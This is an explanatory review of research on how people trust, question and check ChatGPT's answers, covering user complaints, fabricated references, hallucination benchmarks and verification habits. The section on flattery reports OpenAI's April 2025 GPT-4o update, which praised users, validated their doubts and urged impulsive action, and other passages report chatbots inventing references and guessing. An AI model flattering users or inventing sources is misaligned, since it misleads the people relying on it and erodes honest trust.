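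Four of the twelve people whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes data from the internet, though their descriptions also included some idea of prediction. A language model can produce an exact date or a full reference that nobody ever recorded, so a very specific answer is less reassuring than it would be if ChatGPT only retrieved stored data. A student in the same study thought false answers might come from errors in the training data. Such errors can cause false answers, but a model trained on correct data would still give some. The solicitor, the marketing manager and a software tester came closer to how ChatGPT works when they suggested that it tries to put together something that sounds right.

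Others believed that the quality of an answer depends mainly on the question. Students often blamed themselves when Copilot didn't return what they wanted, thinking that a better prompt would have worked. A chef in the study by Zhan and colleagues believed that ChatGPT's information came only from what users type in, and said there was "nothing wrong with the machine". Rewording a question often helps, but a person who blames themselves for every bad answer may keep rewording until they get one they like, with no more reason to believe it than the first.

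Folk theories also affect how people check answers. Many of the Copilot students said they would verify an important answer with a search engine, even though they believed Copilot had used one to write it. Seymour and colleagues question how well this works. A search should catch an invented fact or a misread page, since the user will see what the page says. It is much less likely to catch a mistake on the page itself, because it may return the same page.

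The interviews probably made some of these theories look more definite than they were. The researchers asked students why Copilot had included certain information, and a student who had never thought about it may have invented an explanation on the spot. Copilot also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked, so the idea that it worked like a search engine came partly from these messages.

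### Does an error change people's minds?

Ishaan, a postgraduate at Edinburgh, said he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. After that he used it only for simpler tasks such as correcting grammar. Similarly, a retired man in the study by Zhan and colleagues said he had "gone back to Google after an initial enthusiasm".

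Four of the twelve people in that study came to trust ChatGPT less after running into errors or limitations. Three trusted it more as they discovered its advantages, and another three said their trust had stayed about the same. The paper counts the civil servant in two of these groups and the solicitor in none. In Edinburgh, Tom had come to trust it more because the answers he checked were mostly right, while another student had been sceptical from early on.

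People can come to trust ChatGPT more while also becoming more careful with it. One university lecturer trusted it little at first but more over time. The lecturer also began checking its solutions after first catching a mistake, and used it less for the task that had gone wrong. Asking only whether trust went up or down would not reveal this change, which is close to what appropriate reliance requires.

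Interviews are weak evidence for the order of these events. People may remember their earlier trust as higher than it was, because a story about learning from a mistake is easier to tell than one about vague doubts. They may also have forgotten small errors that came before the memorable one. And ChatGPT changed in the meantime, so a user's trust may have risen during 2023 because the model improved rather than because they had more experience with it.

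Zhan and colleagues interviewed only people who had encountered a false answer, because the survey required it, so every account was bound to include a discovered error. The researchers also asked directly whether trust had changed since the person began using ChatGPT, which invites people to describe a change.

Some parts of these accounts are more reliable than others. Ishaan could hardly be mistaken about having found references that didn't exist, and he could check his old conversations to see when it happened. He also doesn't need to rely on memory to say what he would trust ChatGPT with now. His account of how much he trusted it before is the least reliable part, because he has to recall it and his chat history doesn't record it.

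In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants wrote diary entries after their conversations about what had influenced their trust. Eleven of them, nearly half, came to trust the chatbot more after confirming that its information was credible. One wrote that a reply was "almost similar to what the doctor told me". Such entries don't depend on memories from months ago, but having to write about trust may make people check more than they normally would.

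Chat histories can show what people did after an error, but not what they believed. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, stronger than any kind of completed task. Signs of struggle, such as frustration and repeated rewording, predicted that students would give up.

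The researchers think that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits and corrects a mistake. They may be right, but ChatGPT usually apologises because a user has complained, and users who complain may already intend to come back. Students who come back also don't necessarily believe the next answer. They may want help with code, having decided never to ask it for a reference again.

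## What users complain about

People often complain that ChatGPT gets facts wrong, and even more often that it has misunderstood them. The most detailed count, from ChatGPT's first year, is in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people on Prolific to look through their own ChatGPT conversations from the past month and pick out answers that had disappointed them. They discarded conversations that people had held for fun or barely remembered, and any with models other than GPT-3.5, which left 377 disappointing answers from 94 people.

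Participants chose from seven types of complaint, which the researchers had drawn from 59 earlier papers on the faults of language models. They could choose several types for one answer, and they rated on a scale of 1 to 10 how dissatisfied each had left them.

| Complaint | What it covers | Share of the 377 answers | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intent | The answer misses the user's aim, instructions or situation | 45% | 5.6 |
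| Shallow content | The answer is too general, thin or unoriginal | 28% | 5.1 |
| Format and attitude | The length, structure or tone is wrong | 28% | 6.1 |
| Inaccuracy | The answer is false, outdated or inconsistent | 22% | 6.5 |
| Unclear grounds | The user can't tell what the answer rests on | 7% | 4.8 |
| Refusal | ChatGPT declines to answer | 7% | 6.4 |
| Unethical content | The answer is harmful, unlawful or biased | 1% | 6.3 |

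The paper gives a lower figure for misunderstood intent, 32%, because it divides by the total number of complaints (522) rather than the number of answers. Inaccuracy had the highest severity score, but the only clear statistical difference was between inaccuracy and shallow content.

These figures can't show how often ChatGPT disappoints people, because the researchers collected only bad answers. They also paid 75p for each extra one, which may have brought in some trivial complaints. Inaccuracy probably ranks too low, because people notice at once when an answer is irrelevant but may never notice that a date is wrong.

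Complaints ranked similarly in a more recent count. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) analysed 194 ChatGPT conversations that 25 American college students had sent in, each with a note on how it had gone. By the students' own accounts, 45 conversations (23%) had failed. In 15 of these, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant, in 10 it never produced anything usable despite repeated attempts, and 7 contained factual errors. In another 11, the student was unhappy but the researchers couldn't tell why. The students sent in conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so the failure rate across all their ChatGPT use could be higher or lower.

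The two studies differ on how much inaccuracy bothers people. Students in Ojewale and colleagues' study rated conversations with factual errors 3.6 out of 5 on average, and those in which ChatGPT had misunderstood them 2.8. One student gave 4 out of 5 to a long conversation that "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Seven conversations are too few to settle the matter. Kim and colleagues also asked a different question, how bad each fault was, whereas the students rated whole conversations, which may have been useful apart from the error.

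### What people do after a bad answer

Kim and colleagues also asked what people had typed next and how well it had worked, again from 1 to 10.

| Response | Example | Share | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying more precisely what they want | Asking for a healthy dinner with tomatoes instead of just a dinner | 38% | 6.0 |
| Doing nothing about it | Ending the conversation | 34% | Not rated |
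| Pointing out the error | "It was wrong" | 15% | 4.2 |
| Repeating the request | Sending the same words in capitals | 9% | 4.0 |
| Changing the task | Asking for figures from 2021 instead of the latest ones | 3% | 5.2 |

People most often gave up after ChatGPT refused a request or when they couldn't see how it had reached its answer. This is understandable, since in either case users have little idea what to change.

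The paper's figures on success are inconsistent. It reports that people tried to fix 66% of their problems and resolved 58% of those, which works out to 38% of all problems, but it gives the overall figure as 28%. On either figure, most problems remained unresolved. The abstract reads as if 72% of attempts failed, but that 72% includes the problems nobody tried to fix.

Participants also rated their own knowledge of how language models work. Those with little knowledge complained more about shallow content (27% of their complaints, against 18% for those with more) and about refusals (9% against 4%). Kim and colleagues suggest that these less knowledgeable participants expected too much creativity from ChatGPT. They complained less about inaccuracy (12% against 17%), though the paper's abstract reverses this. This doesn't show that they received fewer false answers, since they may have asked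 about different things or missed errors that better-informed users caught.

The paper also concludes that people with little knowledge make less effort to fix a bad answer, but the gap disappeared when the researchers averaged over people. Those with little knowledge did nothing in 39% of cases, compared with 31% for the others, but a few people who submitted many answers can shift figures like these. Averaged over people, the figures were 44% and 47%, respectively.

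Satisfaction is hard to measure from chat records because some disappointed users don't say so. *WildFeedback* (2024) sorts signs of dissatisfaction in users' messages into types, such as wanting more detail, wanting a different style or implying that the chatbot ignored the question. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) reuses Kim and colleagues' data to test whether a newer model, GPT-5.1, can detect unstated dissatisfaction from a single message. Methods that rely on users' messages can't detect disappointment when the user closes the window without replying.

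### Complaints about health answers

People who look up health information with generative AI worry most about accuracy. In *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, Alon and Levkovich (2026) reviewed 27 studies of these users and reported that 13 (48%) raised concerns about credibility and trust.

The 48% is the share of studies that reported such concerns, not the share of users who have them. An interview study in which a few people worried about accuracy counts as much as a survey of thousands in which most did. Researchers also can't report a concern they never asked about or looked for. For example, only two studies reported limited prompting skill, perhaps because researchers rarely watch how well people write prompts.

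Even as a count of studies, 13 looks too high. The review lists its 27 studies by type, and five of the 13 works that it cites for credibility concerns are not on that list. They include two literature reviews and two commentaries, which its own rules exclude. The same problem affects most of the other barriers:

| Barrier | Number of studies reported | Cited works that are among the 27 |
|---|---|---|
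| Credibility and trust | 13 | 8 |
| Trouble retaining, comparing or judging information in the interface | 5 | 5 |
| Unsuitable for complex, urgent or emotional situations | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data security | 4 | 2 |
| Limited prompting skill | 2 | 1 |

Some of the citations may have the wrong numbers. Credibility ranks first in both columns, so its position is more reliable than the percentages. The interface problems come partly from studies of voice assistants, where people can't reread an answer or see two claims side by side. These problems apply less to someone reading ChatGPT on a screen.

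People in these studies usually worked around the problems by limiting what they used the chatbot for. They asked it what a term meant or whether a symptom might need attention, but went to a doctor or a trusted website when more was at stake.

### Plans that leave out failure

A plan can disappoint someone even if every fact in it is right. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (Wang and Liu, 2025), fourteen people aged from 20 to over 80 thought aloud while planning something long-term with ChatGPT. Half came from university mailing lists and professional networks, and half from Reddit. Each session lasted about two hours and included an interview. They chose their own goals, such as managing anxiety during a doctorate, losing weight, learning about microfinance or travelling around Japan for two weeks.

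Participants valued ChatGPT most for turning a vague goal into steps. One said that dividing the goal up "gave me a sense of control". Others liked having something to think aloud with, especially about matters they didn't want to discuss with a friend. ChatGPT suggested some ideas that one participant had never thought of, and several participants felt more confident afterwards.

Users' main complaint was that the plans were too general and too ideal. A weekly schedule was "just an outline" that took little account of the person's free time. Wang and Liu argue that ChatGPT helps with uncertainty about how to plan, but much less with uncertainty about carrying the plan out. Its plans were written as if the user would succeed, with little about setbacks. A useful exercise plan might, for example, explain what to do after missing two weeks through illness, because many people will miss some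 time.

The point about failure comes more from the researchers than from the participants. Participants said plans were unrealistic, and one wasn't sure a plan would work, but nobody quoted asked for a section on what might go wrong. The interviewers also explained the idea of uncertainty before asking about it. The researchers didn't follow up with the participants, so the study can't show whether the plans failed or a warning would have helped.

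The study's design may also have made the plans more generic than usual. Eleven of the fourteen people used at least one prompt template from the researchers, and the first template gave ChatGPT little more than a goal and the person's current situation. The researchers also supplied a free account and switched off its memory, so ChatGPT couldn't use information about the person from earlier conversations.

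### False answers

When users in Kim and colleagues' study noticed a false answer, their most common response was to tell ChatGPT, but 57% of attempts to resolve inaccuracy failed. Students in Ammari and colleagues' study wrote messages like "thats still wrong", and one gave ChatGPT the correct answer and promised to ask the question again.

Correcting ChatGPT can help with a long task, but it is little use for looking things up, because someone who knows the right answer doesn't need to ask. Objecting to a doubtful answer is also a poor way to check it, since a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer whether or not the objection is right. The underlying difficulty, as a student quoted in *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024) put it, is that "you can never tell if it's wrong or not".

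Models have improved since these complaints, but they still guess. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a wrong answer lowers the score but declining to answer does not. This removes the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise in most tests. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero at the launch, and the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 44 during 2026. The company has revised the test since the launch, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable.

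Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* answer correctly, where the alternative was to decline or give only part of the answer. These are some rates from October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
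| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The company reported the 59% figure in a November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the 50% and 11% figures in an October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Both 4% figures are on the test's results page at Artificial Analysis.

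The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly. A rate of 4% means it answers fewer than two of them wrongly and leaves the user without a full answer to the rest. A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier 2026 list, at 1%, probably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

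The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask ChatGPT. They test what a model has learned, so someone whose chatbot searches the web may see fewer errors. Ordinary users may also not have the model or setting listed in the table. The complaint still holds for obscure facts, but these rates don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong about everyday topics such as headaches or boiled eggs.

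Training a model to decline more often would reduce false answers, but it might also make users less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true answers, false answers and refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these responses in October 2025, some of them deliberately false. People were most satisfied with the true answers, followed by the false answers and then the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

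Giving a reason for a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People did not rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

The experiment probably understates how much people would value an honest refusal. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, and believing a false answer had no consequences for them. The refusals without a reason were a single blunt sentence that didn't suggest where else to look. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might prefer a refusal to a guess.

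### Missing and misleading sources

Complaints that ChatGPT gives no sources have largely given way to complaints about the sources it gives. GPT-3.5 couldn't search the web, and one workaround Kim and colleagues describe was to give up on current information and ask about 2021. ChatGPT search has made that unnecessary. But a student in Ojewale and colleagues' study asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources and found only four useful. Another said ChatGPT sometimes invented the details of a reference when given a link, but corrected them when given the title.

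The largest test of sources in chatbots' answers, run in 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, covered news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

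The assistants had significant problems in 45% of their answers, but fewer than half that many answers were false. Readers could easily confuse the two figures when Voronoi, a website for charts, describes the 45% as the share of cases in which assistants "misrepresented news content". The 45% is also an average over four products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any of the others, so ChatGPT did better than average.

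The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, and both the models and their search tools have changed since. News is also harder for chatbots than most subjects. The assessors knew the stories and were looking for mistakes. Ordinary readers would probably have noticed far fewer, so they would complain about less than 45% of answers even if just as many had problems.

When people doubt a chatbot's sources, they open the links, look elsewhere or ask the chatbot about them. One of Wang and Liu's participants, who was planning a fitness routine, asked ChatGPT where its figures came from and whether it had guessed. They also said they would check the Mayo Clinic's website, which is the better method because a chatbot may also be wrong about its sources.

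### Generic and long answers

Asking for something more specific works fairly well. In Kim and colleagues' study, detailed instructions averaged 6.3 out of 10 for effectiveness, and requests about format, such as "make it shorter", averaged 6.5. Adding background about the user's situation was somewhat less effective, at 5.4, though only 26 prompts did this. A request to shorten an answer is hard to misunderstand, and the user can see immediately whether it has worked. ChatGPT has more difficulty working out how someone's job or health should change a plan.

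Users complain that answers are too generic or too long, and fixing one problem can cause the other. An answer about headaches will be long if it covers every kind and generic if it covers only what they have in common. ChatGPT could avoid both problems by asking a question first. One of Wang and Liu's participants, who was planning a trip to Japan, complained that it hadn't asked how many people were going, even though "the plan will be totally different" depending on the number. The participant eventually told ChatGPT to ask for more details, and it then produced a day-by-day itinerary.

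People also want different amounts of detail, so a single default length can't suit everyone. The participant with the anxiety plan found that very detailed plans made the anxiety worse, while those planning trips wanted exact routes and times.

Users still complained about generic answers in the 2026 study by Ojewale and colleagues, but not everyone minded. One student called a list of ideas "really generic" but said they preferred that, since ChatGPT didn't know much about them. Users usually have to disclose more to get a more personal answer, and privacy is one of the concerns in the health review.

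### Misunderstood questions and lost context

The most common complaint in both the 2023 and 2026 studies was that ChatGPT misunderstood the user. The 2026 study is much smaller, with 45 failures, and its students also used ChatGPT for coding and coursework, not only to look things up. But information requests failed about as often as requests overall (27% against 23%), so the failures were not confined to coding.

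Some misunderstandings come from ChatGPT and others from an unclear request. One student pasted in a quoted passage to ask about its grammar, and was annoyed that ChatGPT didn't recognise the quotation marks and bracketed dots as signs of a quotation, even though the request was clear enough. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning*, another student asked for an essay outline without saying which points to include, and got three "amazing points" that weren't the ones the student wanted to make.

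One possible remedy is for software to work out what the user meant and reword the question. Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*, and found that people tended to prefer the answer to their own wording, even when the model had identified their intent correctly. Rewording may have lost details that mattered to them, or made a casual question sound too formal.

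Lost context can mean that ChatGPT lacks information from an earlier conversation or that it fails to use something the user has just said. ChatGPT's memory can help with the first problem. Wang and Liu's participants couldn't benefit from it, so their wish for a system that remembers them is weak evidence about ChatGPT as most people use it.

Memory doesn't help when ChatGPT ignores details it already has. One participant planning a trip with a night arrival said that ChatGPT "still planned as if daytime". In a coding session in the study by Ojewale and colleagues, it kept writing new commands instead of adjusting the earlier ones. Users usually repeat the detail and ask for a revision, but this works only if they spot the mistake. A traveller who skims the itinerary may not notice that the first museum will be closed by the time they land.

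### The work of prompting

All this rewording, correcting and adding context takes effort, and saving effort is one of the main reasons people use a chatbot. In Ojewale and colleagues' study, students sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones. Conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without.

Ojewale and colleagues take long conversations as a sign of difficulty rather than engagement, a useful warning for anyone who measures a product's success by counting messages. But follow-ups don't necessarily make things worse, and 70% of the conversations with follow-ups still succeeded. A student who gets a good answer straight away has less reason to write again, so the difficult questions end up in the longer conversations.

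Some users give up. One student decided "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting", and another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. Some participants in Mittal and colleagues' diary study complained of losing control over their search.

Beginners face a harder problem, because asking a good question often requires some knowledge of the subject. A student in *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* asked, "But how are you supposed to know those right questions?" One of Wang and Liu's participants, who wanted to make films, had the same difficulty. Beginners can pick up the right terms by skimming web search results. A chatbot can explain the terms too, but only if it mentions them or the user thinks to ask.

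Users often keep rewording a question. A participant in Wang and Liu's study would adjust it "until I get what I want", which is sensible for a fitness plan but risky for a question of fact. Kim and colleagues propose that ChatGPT instead offer choices for the vague words in a question, such as which period "recent" refers to. Researchers have since built and tested interfaces like this.

### Flattery

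None of these studies counts complaints about flattery separately. Kim and colleagues put sycophancy partly under inaccuracy and partly under format and attitude. The clearest complaint comes from an aspiring health influencer in Wang and Liu's study, who said, "If it didn't compliment people so much, it would be more believable."

The best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly noticed that it praised and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

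OpenAI says that after pretraining, reward signals score a model's answers so that it learns to produce more of what scores well. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The company believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

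OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model from going out. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. It has since said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

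This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the training data. But OpenAI is admitting its own mistake, and the account fits the evidence that people who rate answers prefer those that agree with them. Complaints are also a poor measure of flattery, because users objected when the praise became absurd but had apparently rewarded milder praise with their ratings.

OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so complaints about it don't apply to the current ChatGPT. Wang and Liu published the more general complaint several months later, so it is harder to dismiss. Users can ask for criticism, or describe their own plan as somebody else's to make flattery less likely. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study rated requests for a different tone at only 4.7 out of 10, though that rating comes from just eleven attempts, most of them probably about formality. A change of tone may also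 remove the compliments but not the agreement, so someone who asks "it's just stress, isn't it?" could still get a yes in a less friendly tone.

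## Watching people search and check answers

Surveys and interviews mostly record what people say about checking answers, so researchers can learn more by watching them search, as they did in four small studies. Capra and Arguello gave students a chat window beside a search engine in March 2023. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) used nearly the same software for health questions. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) had people put the same questions to Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. For *How AI Is Changing Search Behaviors*, Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025) of Nielsen Norman Group, which studies how people use websites and apps, let people research whatever they liked.

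| Study | Who took part | Tools | What they looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capra and Arguello | 10 students aged 19 to 33 | GPT-3.5 beside Bing results | Osmosis and diffusion, measures for choosing shares, income inequality |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | 22 people aged 23 to 60, found mainly through a German university | GPT-3.5 beside Bing results | Four yes-or-no questions about treatments |
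| Wardle and colleagues | 27 people aged 19 to 80 in the eastern United States, in summer and autumn 2024 | Google, then ChatGPT (mostly GPT-3.5), then Alexa | Whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and a question of their own |
| Moran and colleagues | 9 people in North America and Britain | Any they chose | Travel, home repairs, the American Civil War and other topics of their own |

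The chat in the first two studies gave no links to sources, and many participants in the third complained that ChatGPT gave none. So evidence on whether people open a chatbot's links has to come from studies of newer tools.

### Which questions go where

Capra and Arguello saw three patterns. Some students ignored the chat. Others searched the web and turned to the chat when a specific question came up. One of these students was reading about a measure called total return to shareholders, began to doubt it, and asked the chat about the measure's limitations. A third group first asked the chat for an overview and a list of terms, then searched the web for each term.

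Many people in Wardle and colleagues' study also called ChatGPT a "starting point". One said a quick summary would help them work out what to ask Google, instead of typing something generic and rephrasing it. This is a fairly safe way to use a tool that makes mistakes, since a bad search term wastes only a few seconds. It also helps beginners who don't know the right words to search for.

In Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, eight people switched from web search to chat, twelve times in all, because the search results had disappointed them. People rarely left the chat for that reason, because it always gave an answer. They went back to the web mainly to check its answers. Always getting an answer has both benefits and drawbacks, because a page of poor search results is at least a sign that the question may be hard.

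People who used only the chat for a question were more confident of the answer beforehand (3.5 out of 7 on average) than people who used both tools (2.2). Capra and Arguello's students, by contrast, found the chat most helpful on subjects they knew little about. This is probably because the students had to learn about a whole topic, for which an overview is useful, while the health questions each had one right answer.

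Brown and Rosala describe a similar division in *Users Prefer GenAI for Exploration and Synthesis, Traditional Search for Accuracy-Critical Tasks*, a follow-up to the Nielsen Norman Group study. People chose chatbots when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted or had to combine several sources, and search engines when accuracy was critical.

### The Google habit

People sometimes choose a tool by habit or default rather than by thinking about the question. One of the people Moran and colleagues watched said, "It's always Google for me", and another had stuck with Google because the Chrome browser opened it by default.

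One man looking for a football goal for his 11-year-old son searched Google, and an AI summary gave him the dimensions. He then spent ten minutes reading reviews and writing the options on a sticky note, until the researchers stopped him. He often used ChatGPT for work emails but had never thought of looking things up with a chatbot. Later the researchers had him ask Gemini about a plumbing problem, and he said he should have used it for the goal too. He may have meant it, but he was talking to the people who had just suggested Gemini, and they didn't observe what he used afterward.

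Browsing records suggest that search habits change slowly. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht that compared people who took up chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release with people who had not yet started. The researchers counted people as having taken up chatbots if they visited one at least weekly for three weeks in a row. For about five months, the new users' search behaviour showed no statistically detectable change, so they seem to have added chatbots without cutting back on search at first. Habit may not be the whole reason, because chatbots at the time often invented facts, which gave people good reason to keep using Google.

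### Does it look right?

The quickest check is whether an answer sounds plausible. One of Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants said, "That actually sounds logical", and then treated the question as basically answered. People also compare the answer with what they already know. One of Capra and Arguello's students found the chat easier to trust when it was "affirming" what they had already figured out, and wanted other sources on unfamiliar subjects.

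Capra and Arguello worried that this could lead to what they call trust transference, in which users trust the unfamiliar facts in an answer because they recognise others. For example, if a chatbot gives three reasons for income inequality and the user recognises two, the user may believe the third, though the model could have invented it. Recognising two reasons is weak evidence for the third, because the reasons a user recognises are often the common ones, which a language model is most likely to get right.

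Trust transference is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the study didn't measure it. It didn't include a false third reason to test whether students believed it more often when they already knew the first two. Some students did the opposite and wanted to check whatever they didn't recognise.

About half of Wardle and colleagues' participants trusted an answer partly because it matched something they had seen or heard before. One trusted an AI answer because "it's echoing what I saw already". Everyone researched the question on Google before asking ChatGPT, which encouraged this kind of trust. Agreement between the two tools is weak evidence that an answer is correct if both repeat the same popular pages.

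### Asking the chatbot again

Users can also ask a chatbot to support its answer, but only one of Mayerhofer and colleagues' 22 participants did. After the chatbot said that antioxidants help with female infertility, the participant asked which studies showed this. That led them to the right answer, that antioxidants don't help. One success isn't enough to judge how well the method works, especially with a model that can invent references.

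A much larger study found that few people ask for sources. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, recruited 937 American adults on Prolific in November 2024. They randomly assigned each person one of six topics, three controversial (such as immigration) and three less so (such as rebuilding highways). Participants had to imagine that their neighbours were discussing the topic and send ChatGPT at least five messages to gather information for the discussion. The researchers then looked for eight prompting strategies, including giving background, setting a length and asking for references.

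Xue and colleagues could analyse 747 of the conversations, in which only 54 people (7%) asked for references. At least one of the eight strategies was used by 179 people, or 24% of the conversations analysed. The paper reports 19% because it divides by all 937 participants. Better-educated people and those who leaned towards the Democrats used more strategies. Most people just asked plain questions, which Xue and colleagues think may be enough because ChatGPT usually understands them. This works for getting an answer but doesn't help anyone check it.

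The study also suggests that ChatGPT's answers can influence people who dislike them. When ChatGPT's wording was more complex, people rated the answers as lower in quality and ChatGPT as less likeable and less intelligent, but they came away with more favourable views of topics such as vaccines and immigration, after accounting for their earlier opinions. The researchers randomised the topic but not the complexity, so they can't show that complex wording caused either result. People who asked harder questions may have received more complex answers and been more open to persuasion anyway.

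### Opening a link or running a search

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked twelve students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The study covers the chatbots as they were in July 2025. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still high for most of the chatbots.

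The main text doesn't define these rates, which could be shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is quite diligent. If 12% is instead the share of answers in which they clicked on a reference, they opened none in about seven answers out of eight. The second reading better fits Ouyang and Narechania's description of students often agreeing with an answer without looking at its references.

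*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) has the best record of which pages people open. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. An answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, with working links, appeared above the options. The researchers deliberately made about half of the chatbot's answers wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for Google results or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

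Most people either checked every answer or checked none. 82 people opened at least one page outside AI tools for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the other 54 did so for only some questions. People were less likely to open such pages if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. They checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, but the researchers had edited the answers so that the two looked alike.

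The chatbot's own links made up 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. That total seems to include pages of search results, and the search button was right below the chat, so 1% may understate people's interest in chatbot links in other settings. Still, these people preferred starting a new search to following the chatbot's links. A new search can help because a chatbot may cite only pages that fit its answer. But it won't reveal that a cited page differs from the chatbot's answer, as the NHS page did in the Copilot study, unless the search returns that page.

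### Asking a person

Researchers rarely see people check an answer with someone else, because this usually happens after the session ends. One participant in Wardle and colleagues' study, who was still "skeptical 100%" about ChatGPT, liked its summary on St John's wort and planned to ask around, perhaps at a herbal shop. Others would take a summary to a doctor's appointment. Browsing records miss these checks, so they probably make people look less careful than they are.

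### Counting the checks

Mayerhofer and colleagues coded each participant's behaviour on each question, which gave them 88 cases. They counted four tactics as verification, and a participant could use several on one question.

| Tactic | Web search only (26 cases) | Chat only (17) | Both (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at where a result came from | 16 | 0 | 27 |
| Comparing with what they already knew | 7 | 0 | 15 |
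| Looking for agreement between sources | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Judging which source was better | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The researchers call the first and most common tactic "Trust", by which they mean noticing where a result came from rather than simply believing an answer. For example, someone might pick a page because they know its publisher. This takes little effort and doesn't test whether the claim is true.

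People used any of these tactics in only one of the 17 chat-only cases, but this is weak evidence that people rarely check a chatbot. The chat showed no sources, so people couldn't use the most common tactic. Anyone who checked the chat's answer with a web search was counted in the "both" column, so the chat-only column is, almost by definition, made up of people who didn't check elsewhere.

Five of the 22 people used none of the four tactics on any question, while at least two used one on every question. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split with a newer model and working links.

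### When checking doesn't help

One of the five who never checked, Participant 4, asked whether traction (stretching the spine) helps low back pain. The web results were mostly about causes and treatments in general, while the chat gave "a pretty clear answer", which Participant 4 accepted even though it was wrong. Participant 9 said that "with the AI, you have much more reliable answers", and also ended up with a wrong answer. Participant 13 noticed that the chat gave no source and that there was no way to tell whether it was right, but then decided to trust it "100%".

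People who did check were about as likely to be right as those who didn't. Across the 88 cases, the correlation between using at least one of the tactics and answering correctly was 0.03. The results for each question help explain why. The correct answers come from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment.

| Does it work? | Right answer | Right before searching | Right afterwards | Confidence before | Confidence afterwards |
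|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealants against tooth decay | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
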